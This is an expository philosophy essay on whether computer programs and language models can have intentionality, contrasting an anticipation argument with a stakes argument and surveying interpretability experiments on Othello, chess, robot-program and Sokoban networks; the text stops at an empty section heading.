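# Whether computer programs can mean anything, and whether meaning requires something at stake

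## The question and the notions it needs

Intentionality is the property of being about something. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the examples of a belief about icebergs and a film about Paris, whereas icebergs and Paris are not about anything. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether the states of a computer program can have this property. If they can, a program might have it independently, or only because of the people who write the program and read its output. Some authors hold that things can mean something to a system only if it has something to lose, as a living thing does because it can starve.

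A thermostat turns on the heat when the room falls a degree below the setting. A swimming bacterium holds its course for longer when the sugar around it is growing more concentrated. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is given the sentence "It is freezing in here" and suggests closing the window. Each responds to a condition, but does the cold mean anything to the thermostat, or the sugar to the bacterium, or the sentence to the model? We can easily give three different answers, but it is hard to say what justifies the difference.

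In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy credited a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that he did so partly as a provocation, and that anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. But he held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He added that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to human language and not to the device. The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise is false.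 By his own account, he asserted this without argument. Moving beyond these opposing verdicts requires some definitions.

### Aboutness, content and error

A fear of dogs, a memory of last summer and an intention to go shopping all have intentionality, because each is about something. Intentionality has little to do with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term's modern use to Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that all mental phenomena have intentionality and nothing else does. Many philosophers now reject that thesis.

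Aboutness is puzzling because its object need not exist. Children believe in Santa Claus, and as Dennett and Haugeland point out, someone can want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one. Ordinary physical relations, such as sitting next to someone, require both things to exist. The puzzle matters for machines because a system that anticipates a frost tonight is already in a state that concerns a future event, which does not exist yet and may never happen.

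The content of a state or sentence is how it represents the thing it is about. Two beliefs about the same kettle differ in content if one is that the kettle is hot and the other is that it is empty. Content determines truth conditions, the circumstances in which the belief or sentence would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example "Lionel Jospin is a Socialist", which is true if and only if a particular man, the former French prime minister, has the property of being a Socialist.

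Desires and orders have content too, though nobody calls them true or false. Elizabeth Anscombe used a shopping list to explain how they differ from descriptions. If a shopper is working from the list and the purchases don't match it, the shopper has made a mistake. If a detective follows the shopper and writes down each purchase, a mismatch is a mistake in the detective's list. In software, an instruction resembles the shopper's list, and a record of a sensor reading resembles the detective's.

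Misrepresentation is having content that the world does not match. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge when the carton is empty misrepresents the fridge. Any theory of content has to allow for this. Smoke "means" fire in the sense that there is no smoke without fire, so it cannot misrepresent fire, whereas a person can shout the word "fire" in a building where nothing is burning. So a state that reliably accompanies some condition does not yet have content in the full sense. Something must also make certain occurrences of the state errors.

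Dennett and Haugeland describe a vending machine that accepts American quarters. A metal slug of the right weight and size puts the machine into the same internal state as a real coin does. People call that a mistake. Physically, though, the machine has responded as anything built that way would, and it could equally be described as a flawless detector of quarters-or-slugs. It is a quarter detector that has gone wrong because the people who designed it, bought it and rely on it intend it to detect quarters.

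### Meaning to an observer and meaning to the system

The machine's error, then, is an error by its owner's standard. The owner has lost a drink, but nothing in the example suggests that the machine is worse off. This illustrates the difference between a state meaning something to an observer and meaning something to the system that is in that state. For example, a fever means infection to a doctor whether or not it means anything to the patient.

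A thing has derived meaning if it means something only because someone else uses or interprets it, as ink marks on a page do. Original meaning, also called intrinsic intentionality, does not come from an interpreter.

On the traditional view, the marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people use them to express their beliefs about him. Signposts and pictures also get their meaning from the beliefs of the people who use them. *Original* is often taken to imply more than independence from interpreters. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on agency in language models, describes an intrinsically intentional state as one that has meaning for the subject who is in it. It helps to keep the two ideas apart, because a theory may account for one without settling the other.

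One such theory, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, ties the meaning of words to the functions they serve. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's application of it, on which a language model's words have truth conditions because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper objects that even if this is right, it does not follow that the model carries out the mapping intentionally or has any mental properties. The words could be true or false without the model meaning anything by them.

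### Programs, rules and trained networks

A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out in order. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes such a machine as having a store that holds numbers in numbered positions, a unit that performs simple operations such as adding, and a control that fetches the instructions one after another. The instructions are themselves numbers in the store. In Turing's example, 6809430217 tells the machine to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302; the final 17 specifies the operation.

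A conditional rule is an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, do that". One of Turing's rules makes the machine jump to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 contains a zero, and otherwise carry on with the next line. Programmers call this branching. It lets a short program do different things in different circumstances, or repeat a step until some condition is met. Turing compared it to a notice that a mother pins up in the hall so that she doesn't have to ask her son Tommy every morning to check whether her shoes are ready at the cobbler's. The instructions on it are to call for the shoes each morning and to destroy the notice once he comes home with them.

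The analogy explains the mechanism well, but it adds a reader, Tommy, who knows what shoes are and can tell when he has them. The machine only has to compare the contents of position 4505 with zero. The programmer might use a zero there to record that the shoes are ready. The dispute is over whether the zero is about shoes in any sense that doesn't depend on the programmer.

Language models are a harder case because nobody writes out the rules by which they choose words. Engineers write a program that multiplies and adds very large arrays of numbers, which start out more or less arbitrary. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the same error would be smaller next time. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing, and developers usually then train it further on people's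 ratings of its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people do not program the company's Claude models directly, and that the models learn their own strategies during training, which the developers cannot at first understand.

Anyone can point to a hand-written rule and ask its author what it is for. The model that suggests closing the window has no line that reads "if someone complains of the cold, mention the window". Whatever produces the suggestion is spread across many numbers, and researchers have to find it by experiment. The network still runs on a program in Turing's sense, but that program's conditional instructions mostly manage the arithmetic. So "software that branches on conditions" can refer either to an explicit test that a programmer wrote or to a sensitivity to conditions that training produced, and an argument that works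 for one may not work for the other.

### The two arguments

The first argument, which may be called the anticipation argument, runs:

1. To mean something is to anticipate consequences.
2. Software that branches on conditions anticipates consequences.
3. So software that branches on conditions means something.

Anticipation here means a present state that specifies a future outcome, guides action accordingly, and can turn out wrong. The last condition is needed to allow for misrepresentation. If nothing could count as the anticipation failing, it would be like smoke, which can indicate fire but can't misrepresent it.

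Against this stands the stakes argument:

1. Nothing means anything to a system that has nothing at stake.
2. Software has nothing at stake.
3. So nothing means anything to software.

A system's stakes are what it stands to gain or lose by what happens. Authors disagree about what stakes consist of. Survival is the most common proposal, but some propose feeling, or commitment to getting things right. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the intuition that meaning requires stakes with an encyclopedia loaded into a computer and fitted with a question-answering system. A naive user might think there was somebody at the other end, but the two write that the device "has no goals of its own" beyond the artificial one of answering questions correctly, and that whatever meaning people find in it comes from their own use of it. They call this theme persuasive but not really an argument, and the stakes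 argument is an attempt to turn it into one.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise. But the two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other. The anticipation argument's conclusion is that software means something, without specifying to whom. A person could accept that and still hold that nothing means anything *to* the software, if all its meaning is derived. The arguments conflict only if the anticipation argument is meant to establish meaning for the system itself, as its more ambitious defenders intend.

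Searle rejects the anticipation argument. His Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for symbols he cannot read, led him to conclude that running a program is never enough for intentionality. Which premise he would reject depends on what "anticipates" means. If a bare computation counts as anticipating, he would deny that anticipating is enough for meaning. If anticipating requires a state that is about the future, he would deny that any program has such a state just by being a program. Stakes play no part in his argument. Searle attributed intentionality to the causal powers of brains, and he allowed that some other chemistry might have them too.

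Others doubt that language models mean anything because they think meaning depends on what speakers intend. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the models lack the necessary intention to refer or communicate. This intention may be implicit, and the speaker need not be able to put it into words. On this view, anticipating consequences is not enough to give words meaning. Millikan's followers also deny that meaning is anticipation, but they do so because they think a state's meaning depends on the history of selection, learning or design that gave it its function.

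Functionalists hold that what makes something a mental state is the part it plays in a system, and they typically reject the claim that meaning requires stakes. Dennett goes further and denies that anything has original meaning in the traditional sense. He argues that a remembered shopping list has exactly the same status as one on paper. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) likewise drops the distinction between original and derived intentionality, for both silicon and biological tissue. If they are right, there is no deeper kind of meaning for stakes to supply.

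Enactivists are the firmest supporters of the stakes argument. They think meaning comes from the way an organism keeps itself alive, so they would attribute it to the bacterium but not to the thermostat. Some researchers agree that meaning requires stakes but doubt that machines must lack them, and propose to build a machine that has something to lose.

### Meaning, understanding and consciousness

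Consciousness does not appear in either argument. A state is conscious, in the sense used here, when there is something it is like to be in it, as with a toothache. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind treat consciousness and intentionality as separate problems, so that solving one would not automatically solve the other. A printed sentence has content, though only derived content, and no experience. A person in dreamless sleep presumably still believes that five is a prime number.

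Understanding is a further notion, which Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, describes as a relation to what one's symbols represent. It involves commitment to their content, sensitivity to error and responsiveness to reasons. A phrase book contains meaningful sentences but doesn't understand them. To separate meaning from consciousness, Krzanowski imagines a person copying Egyptian hieroglyphs they cannot read. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier.

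The example shows that a conscious person can produce signs without understanding what they mean. It shows less about original meaning in general, because the copier still has meaningful thoughts about the pen, the paper and the shapes. It also does not show that meaning could exist without consciousness, and Krzanowski does not claim that it does.

Some philosophers hold that intentionality derives from consciousness. Searle later defended a "connection principle", on which a state that is not available to consciousness is not genuinely mental, and Galen Strawson makes conscious experience the mark of the mental. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye reverse the order and treat conscious experience as a kind of representation. The order affects what could settle whether the language model has original meaning. For Searle and Strawson, proof that the model anticipates consequences would not be enough,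 because someone would also have to show that it could be conscious. Dretske and Tye could settle what its states represent before taking up consciousness.

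## Whether an if-then rule anticipates a consequence

The anticipation argument starts from the premise that to mean something is to anticipate consequences. The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce proposed clarifying a concept by considering which effects we take its object to have that might conceivably matter in practice. Our conception of those effects is "the whole of our conception of the object". To call a thing hard, for example, is only to say that many other substances will not scratch it.

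For Peirce, a belief is a habit or "rule of action", and beliefs differ only if they lead to different conduct. A perception triggers the habit (its *when*), and the habit's purpose is to produce a result that the senses can detect (its *how*). A conditional rule in a program also has a trigger and a response, which seems to support the view that programs mean something, but it is less clear that the rule has a purpose.

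C. I. Lewis, a Harvard philosopher in the same tradition, gave the idea a logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* sets it out as "given S, if A, then E", where S is a sensory cue, A an action and E the experience that would follow. For example, given that I seem to see a doorknob, if I seem to reach out and grasp it, I will seem to feel something hard and round. A single failure refutes such a conditional, but it can't be conclusively proved by success. An ordinary statement such as "There is a doorknob in front of me" is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of these conditionals, each qualified by "in all probability". Lewis concluded that only a being that acts can know anything about the world.

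Two details of this analysis matter for machines. The first is that Lewis wanted a stronger "if" than the one in elementary logic, where "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so "if I flap my arms, I will fly" is true of anyone who keeps still. His "if" expresses a real connection, such as cause and effect, so the conditional can be false even when nobody performs the act. Any system that compares options needs this stronger "if", because it will carry out only one of them. The second detail is that, for Lewis, knowledge begins with these conditionals, which can be wrong. According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Lewis, Clarence Irving (1883–1964)*, he did not count a report of how things seem as knowledge, because the person making it could not be mistaken.

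### Instructions and predictions

A line of a program such as "if cold, heat" also has the form of a conditional, but it is an instruction, whereas "if I heat, it will be warm" is a prediction. The instruction can be a bad one, and a machine can fail to carry it out, perhaps because a switch sticks, but the instruction cannot be false. The prediction is false if the heater runs and the room stays cold. Only the prediction describes an outcome, so only it is a conditional of Lewis's kind.

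Peirce used both forms. Schmidt (2020) collected 61 of his formulations in *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism*. In 1903 Peirce wrote that the only meaning of a theoretical judgment lies in its tendency to enforce a practical maxim, a conditional whose second half is a command. In 1905 he wrote that a proposition's meaning lies in the experimental results it predicts. Schmidt thinks the command is closer to what Peirce finally had in mind. On Schmidt's account, the two forms fit together because "If you want result R in conditions C, do A" will never mislead anyone as long as doing A in conditions C would bring about R.

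So a good instruction depends on a true prediction, but it need not contain one. The instruction in Schmidt's version names the result, but a program's rule usually leaves it out. For example, "if cold, heat" doesn't mention warmth. Peirce also would not have accepted the program's rule as a case of meaning. He wrote in 1903 that the "how" of a habit must describe the action as having some aim and cannot refer to mechanical motions, and he later restricted the maxim to conduct that a person controls by deliberation.

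### Two ways to run a heater

Suppose a room is at 18 degrees and the people in it want it between 19 and 21. The room loses 1 degree an hour, and a heater adds 3 degrees for each hour it runs. Once an hour, a device turns the heater on or off for the next hour, using the rule "if below 19, heat". It compares 18 with 19 and switches the heater on.

Another device has a forward model, a component that computes the likely result of an action before the device takes it. The model computes 18 − 1 = 17 without heat and 18 − 1 + 3 = 20 with heat. The device picks the option whose result falls in the target band or, if neither does, the one that comes closer. It also switches the heater on, and an observer could not tell the two devices apart.

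Now the occupants install a heater that adds 8 degrees an hour, and they enter the new figure in the model. The model gives 25 with heat and 17 without. These miss the band by 4 and 2 degrees, so the device leaves the heater off. The rule still switches it on, and an hour later the room is at 25.

The room was at 18 degrees both times. The second device behaved differently because of a figure for the effect of heating, which the first device lacks. If the occupants had forgotten to update that figure, the second device would have computed 20, switched the heater on and overheated the room just as the first did, but it would also have contained a prediction that was wrong by 5 degrees. The first device's thermometer might give the wrong present temperature, but the device has no state that could be wrong about the next hour.

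Both devices branch on a condition, since the second one ends with the rule "if heating misses by less, heat". So branching can't be what makes a device anticipate, and the anticipation argument's second premise is false if it covers all software that branches. A narrower premise still holds: software anticipates when it computes what its possible actions would lead to and branches on the results.

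A rule can control temperature well without predicting it, so good control is not evidence of prediction. The rule did badly with the strong heater only because it acted once an hour. If it checked every five minutes, the room would reach about 19.2 degrees after ten minutes and the heater would go off. Frequent feedback can achieve much of what prediction would. The example also leaves open whether the number 25 is about temperature independently of the people who labelled it, who were also the ones who wanted the room between 19 and 21 degrees.

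### Whose anticipation it is

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave the best-known definition of an anticipatory system in *Anticipatory Systems* (second edition, 2012), which he wrote in 1979. Such a system contains a predictive model of itself, its surroundings or both, and uses the model's predictions to control what it does now. The model does not have to be a good one. Rosen contrasted anticipatory systems with reactive systems, whose behaviour depends only on the present and the past. Scientists had avoided the idea of anticipation because it seemed to let the future cause the present. A model removes this difficulty because the prediction exists now, even if the predicted event never happens.

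The device with the forward model meets this definition and the device with the rule does not. Rosen would probably not have welcomed this result, because, as *Predictive and Anticipatory Computing* (2017) notes, he held that living things are not reducible to machines. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, restate his conditions more strictly. The model must run faster than the events it predicts, its predictions must change what the system does, and it must preserve some relevant property of the system itself, such as its organisation. They conclude that current AI systems, including language models, are merely reactive. The heater's model meets the first two conditions, but it preserves the temperature of the room rather than a property of the heater. Requiring self-preservation builds stakes into the definition of anticipation, so anyone who accepts that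 condition has already sided with the stakes argument.

Vidunas, in *Fictionalism of Anticipation*, objects that Rosen's definition is too demanding for simple organisms, because an internal model of oneself and one's surroundings normally takes a brain. He also finds it unclear how a prediction leads to an action, especially when the predicted outcome is bad. The heater example supports this second point, since a prediction alone does not make the device act. With the strong heater, both predictions are unfavourable, and the device can choose only because someone gave it a target band and a way to compare how far each prediction misses it.

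The philosopher Ron Chrisley worked out what else an anticipatory system needs. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, begins with a common formal version of Rosen's definition, which in simplified notation is:

S(t + 1) = F(S(t), P(t + 1))

S(t) is the system's state at time t, and P(t + 1) is its prediction of its next state. The function F determines the next state from both. Chrisley points out that an anticipation occurs at one time and is about another. A person's expectation about 25 December can change between the 23rd and the 24th. The formula also treats the system as closed, whereas most systems receive input from their surroundings and affect them. To predict its future input, such a system may have to model how its output changes its surroundings and how those changes affect its input. The heating device does this in a simple form, with the heater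 as output, the room as surroundings and the thermometer reading as input.

Chrisley also requires an anticipation to be part of the system that anticipates, and to have effects there. Deciding to see a stone as an anticipatory system does not make it one. If an engineer runs the heating model on a laptop, reads the result and flips the switch by hand, the heater and its switch do not anticipate anything. The prediction would belong to the device, in this limited sense, if the same model were in the control box and connected to the switch.

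For the fixed rule, it seems right to say that the programmer did the anticipating. The programmer knew that heating warms rooms and wrote a rule that relies on this, and the device only carries out the rule. Peirce took a similar view of the reasoning machines of his day. In *Logical Machines* (1887), he wrote that a machine has no initiative and cannot choose between possible procedures. He did not think this a defect, since "we do not want it to do its own business, but ours".

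The reply is weaker against the forward model. Dietrich's *Computationalism* (1990), a defence of the view that thinking is computation, compares two devices that output the product of two numbers. One works out 4 × 7 by adding four sevens. The other looks up the answer in a stored table. Dietrich calls only the adding device a multiplier, because someone else had to work out the products before the table could exist. A long enough list of heating rules could likewise match every choice that the forward model makes, but only if someone first worked out each case. The programmer of the model supplied the method of prediction and need never have thought about a room at 16 degrees with the strong heater. The device uses the model to work out that the room would be at 23 degrees with heat and 15 without, so it heats at 16 and not at 18.

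Mihai Nadin, who has written on anticipation since the 1980s, would not call even this anticipation. Nadin (1999), in *Anticipation*, warns against mistaking a machine's simulation of anticipatory features for anticipation itself. His example is software that computes what would happen to a laptop if it fell. He argues that the software shows designers what could happen, and that the designers, not the software, anticipate the fall when they design the laptop. This is convincing about the laptop, because the simulation changes nothing until somebody reads it. But the heating device acts on its prediction without anyone reading it, so the argument doesn't apply there.

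### Grades of anticipation

There are several levels of anticipation between a bare if-then rule and a system that learns from its failed predictions, and it is easy to overestimate a program's level.

A fixed rule ranks lowest, but even fixed rules differ, as Liu (2012) points out in *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*. The Watt governor keeps an engine at a constant speed although no part of it specifies that speed, whereas a thermostat stores a target temperature and compares the room with it. Liu credits the thermostat with "pragmatic intentionality" because it works to bring about an end state that it registered beforehand. But a target, like the shopper's list, cannot be false. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room stays cold, the heating has failed, but the setting has not misrepresented anything.

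Liu goes further, arguing that anticipation doesn't need an internal model. A baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball by moving so that the ball appears to stay at a fixed point, without working out where it will land. The systems theorist Daniel Dubois called anticipation without a model "strong" and anticipation with one "weak". Liu's outfielder is clearly doing something intelligent and directed at the future. But if the catch fails, the strategy alone doesn't imply that the outfielder misrepresented anything. Anyone who counts this as anticipation, and anticipation as meaning, needs another account of error.

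A learned response may or may not include an expectation about its outcome. Suppose a device has recorded that whenever it ran the heater at 18 degrees, the thermometer read 20 an hour later. It now has an expectation that can be false, and will be after a change of heater. Another device might learn only to switch the heater on more readily at 18 degrees because doing so has worked before. This second device has acquired a new instruction but predicts nothing.

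A forward model breaks the outcome into contributions that can change separately, so entering one new figure was enough to change the device's choice. The device with the record would have to rebuild its record. Animals seem to need forward models more urgently, because signals from the arm reach the brain too late to guide a fast reach. Liu cites research on motor control in which the brain predicts the arm's position and velocity from the commands it has sent.

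A system with a forward model can search over alternatives. The heating device compared only two. If it could also run the strong heater for part of the hour, it would find that 22.5 minutes brings the room to 20 degrees, an option that neither device had. Liu illustrates the benefit with a shooter who hits the target once in ten shots and a coach who simulates ten shots and picks the best. Liu puts the resulting accuracy at 100 per cent, but it is nearer 65 per cent if the shots are independent, which is still a large improvement. Liu calls such a system a Popperian machine, after Karl Popper's remark that we can let our hypotheses die in our stead. Researchers have tested trained neural networks for this kind of planning.

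At the last grade, a system revises its model after a failed prediction. The debate over Lewis brought out why this is difficult. Roderick Chisholm objected that "There is a doorknob in front of me" does not imply that I will feel something hard if I reach out, because my fingertips may be numb. Lewis answered that he had claimed only a probability. W. V. Quine concluded that experience tests beliefs in groups, so a failed prediction does not show which belief to give up. If the heating model, with the original heater, predicts 20 and the thermometer reads 18, the heater may be adding 1 degree instead of 3, or the room may be losing 3 instead of 1 because a window is open. Turning the heater off for an hour would show which. A system that can arrange such a test can use its errors, whereas a false prediction has no further effect in the simple forward-model device. The philosopher Mark Bickhard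 built a theory of meaning on errors that a system can detect for itself.

These grades do not strictly build on one another. A chess program can search millions of positions without ever revising its model of the game, while the device that only keeps records can correct them without searching.

### Dietrich's case that people and computers are alike

Dietrich reaches the same conclusion as the anticipation argument without relying on anticipation. He argues that if thinking is computing functions, then computers have intentionality as people do, and neither computers nor people make decisions in the ordinary sense of choosing by an act of will.

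Dietrich's example of a decision is whether to finish a paper or watch football. On the ordinary view, he weighs the options and then wills one of them. Dietrich replaces this with a branching function: if duties outweigh the desire for fun, work on the paper; otherwise, watch football. Once the condition has a value, the next step follows automatically, which leaves no role for the will. He explains agonising as a loop that can arise when two goals interfere. Whenever duty is ahead, the procedure lowers its importance and starts again, and whenever fun is ahead, it raises the importance of duty. If the loop runs more than a million times, an emergency routine takes over and may have to flip a coin.

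This may well show that the will is not an extra ingredient. But the branch is less interesting than how Dietrich evaluates its condition. To find out whether duty outweighs fun, he has to consider whom he would let down and how much he would enjoy the match. He can answer that this weighing is further computation, and nothing in the example rules that out. But that computation would have to represent outcomes, which the forward model does and the fixed rule does not.

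Dietrich's case for intentionality has two parts. First, to explain a system as computing a function, a theorist has to interpret its states as the function's inputs and outputs, which means giving them content. On this account, even a thermostat's states have content. Second, he answers the objection that such content exists only for the theorist. When a computer running the programming language Lisp evaluates "(+ x 1)", it has to look up the value of "x", say "6". The computer therefore treats "x" as standing for something, and what it does next depends on what that is. Dietrich concludes that "x" has a meaning for the computer and not only for its users.

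He concedes that this meaning is the expression "6" and not the number six, which weakens his argument. An index entry that says "see *heating*" also leads to another entry, and someone could follow such references all day without finding out what heating is. Looking up a variable shows that one symbol can direct a machine to another, but not that any of them is about something outside the machine.

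For that, Dietrich relies on the theorist's interpretation, which leads to his most serious difficulty. The sum 18 − 1 + 8 = 25 could describe a room or a bank account with a balance of 18 dollars, a fee of 1 and a deposit of 8, and the function is the same in both cases. Dietrich can't rule out the bank account by pointing to the wires that run to a thermometer and a heater, because he denies that causal connections help to determine content and says that only the function matters.

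A defender of the narrower premise can drop that restriction and let the wires count. But it is still unclear how the wires could connect a state to the future, since next hour's temperature has not yet caused anything. Chrisley's answer, for objects that persist, is that a person can expect a particular ball to fly past in two seconds because that ball has already affected their eyes. Similarly, the thermometer connects the device's prediction to this room, which will still be there in an hour. The device with the fixed rule has the same thermometer but no prediction for it to connect to the room.

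## What experiments find inside trained networks

The designer of the heating device could say what the number 25 stood for, but nobody chose the internal numbers of a trained network. Researchers have looked inside such networks for states that stand for present or future situations, mostly using games and puzzles, where they can check exactly what the situation is.

### Probing and intervention

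A network processes its input in stages called layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These temporary numbers are the network's activations, which are distinct from the lasting numbers that training adjusts. To probe a network, researchers record its activations on many inputs and train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict some fact from them, such as whether a square on a board is empty. If the probe also predicts correctly on new inputs, the activations carry information about that fact.

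Finding information in a network's activations with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. A passer-by can tell the time from a building's shadow, but nothing in the building depends on the shadow. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how a probe could mislead researchers about a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The activations might hold only a list of the moves so far, and the probe might learn the rules during its own training and compute the board position from that list. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple. A linear probe, for example, only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't compute much on its own. Researchers also try the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

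The researchers can test directly whether the network uses the information the probe detects. They change some of the activations partway through the computation, let the network finish and see what happens to the output. Suppose they edit the activations so that the probe's output for one square changes from a black disc to a white one. If the network's predicted moves change as a white disc would require, the network was using those activations to keep track of the square.

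### The Othello board

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, with no board or rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games couldn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

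Linear probes misclassified at least a fifth of the squares. Slightly more complex probes misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a change to one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have been relying on memorised positions from its training.

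*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probing result to a player hearing legal moves called out during a game, then finding a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the current position. In this analogy, the intervention is like swapping one seed for the other kind and hearing different moves called out.

Later work corrected Li and colleagues' conclusion that the network's record of the board was too complex for a linear probe to read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. The network predicts both players' moves, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models in *Revisiting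 the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and found that they learned similar features of the board.

### Programs and the states they lead to

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for representations of future situations as well as present ones like the Othello board. They trained a language model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turn right". Each program followed five pairs of grids showing the situation at the start and at the end. The training text never showed the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

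As the model wrote each command, probes estimated from its internal state which way the robot would now be facing, how far it had moved from its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The best probe was about 82 per cent accurate. It was 79 per cent accurate about the state after the next command, which the model had not yet written, and 77 per cent accurate about the state after the one after that.

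This is weaker evidence of anticipation than it seems. Someone who knew the robot's current state could guess that it wouldn't change and be right 84 per cent of the time one command ahead and 76 per cent two commands ahead. So the probe was less accurate than this guess one command ahead and only slightly more accurate two ahead. But the guess relies on perfect knowledge of the current state, which the probe lacks, and the guess's accuracy falls faster. The activations probably carry some information about what the model will write, but not much.

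Jin and Rinard also tested whether the probe was working out the robot's position from a stored list of commands. They gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move", for example, and trained new probes to find where the robot would be under those meanings. If the model stored only a list of commands, probes should be equally accurate with either set of meanings, but the new probes were only 76 per cent accurate about the current state. This suggests that the model's activations reflect what the commands really do. Jin and Rinard call the test an intervention, but they changed what the probe looked for and not the network's activity, so the test doesn't show that the model uses these states to write its programs.

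### Look-ahead in chess

Chess provides stronger evidence. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network takes in a single position and gives a probability for every legal move. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it and a rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect the probability it gives the knight move.

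The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test this easily. They ran it on a slightly altered position, copied the activations for one square and pasted them into its run on the original puzzle. Replacing the activations for the landing square of the third move (the rook's, in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to turn a 50 per cent probability into 13 per cent. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the landing square of the first move and the square that had been altered, would on average have lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

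One component of the network often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero was enough to cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy from the trained network, compared with 15 per cent from an untrained one.

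Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles in which look-ahead was likely and followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025) later found, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

Look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played had it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it had the right move at some intermediate layer but then played a different one. The network still showed all the signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced the solution with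 a quiet move. When they adjusted activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of these puzzles.

Anticipation, as defined here, has to guide action. In these puzzles, look-ahead raised the probability of the right move, but a learned preference for safe play outweighed it. So we cannot infer what a network will do just from finding a prediction inside it, even one that affects the output.

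### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a training program strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. The network's design included no model of what its moves would do.

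The researchers counted a network as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. Combined, their predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network started with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one before moving. The researchers could steer the network's actions by editing these internal plans.

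In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of the same general kind. Some of the network's learned numbers encode how each action changes a position. The network uses them to extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace it. These processes amount to part of a forward model together with a search, both learned in training rather than programmed.

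### A rhyme chosen in advance

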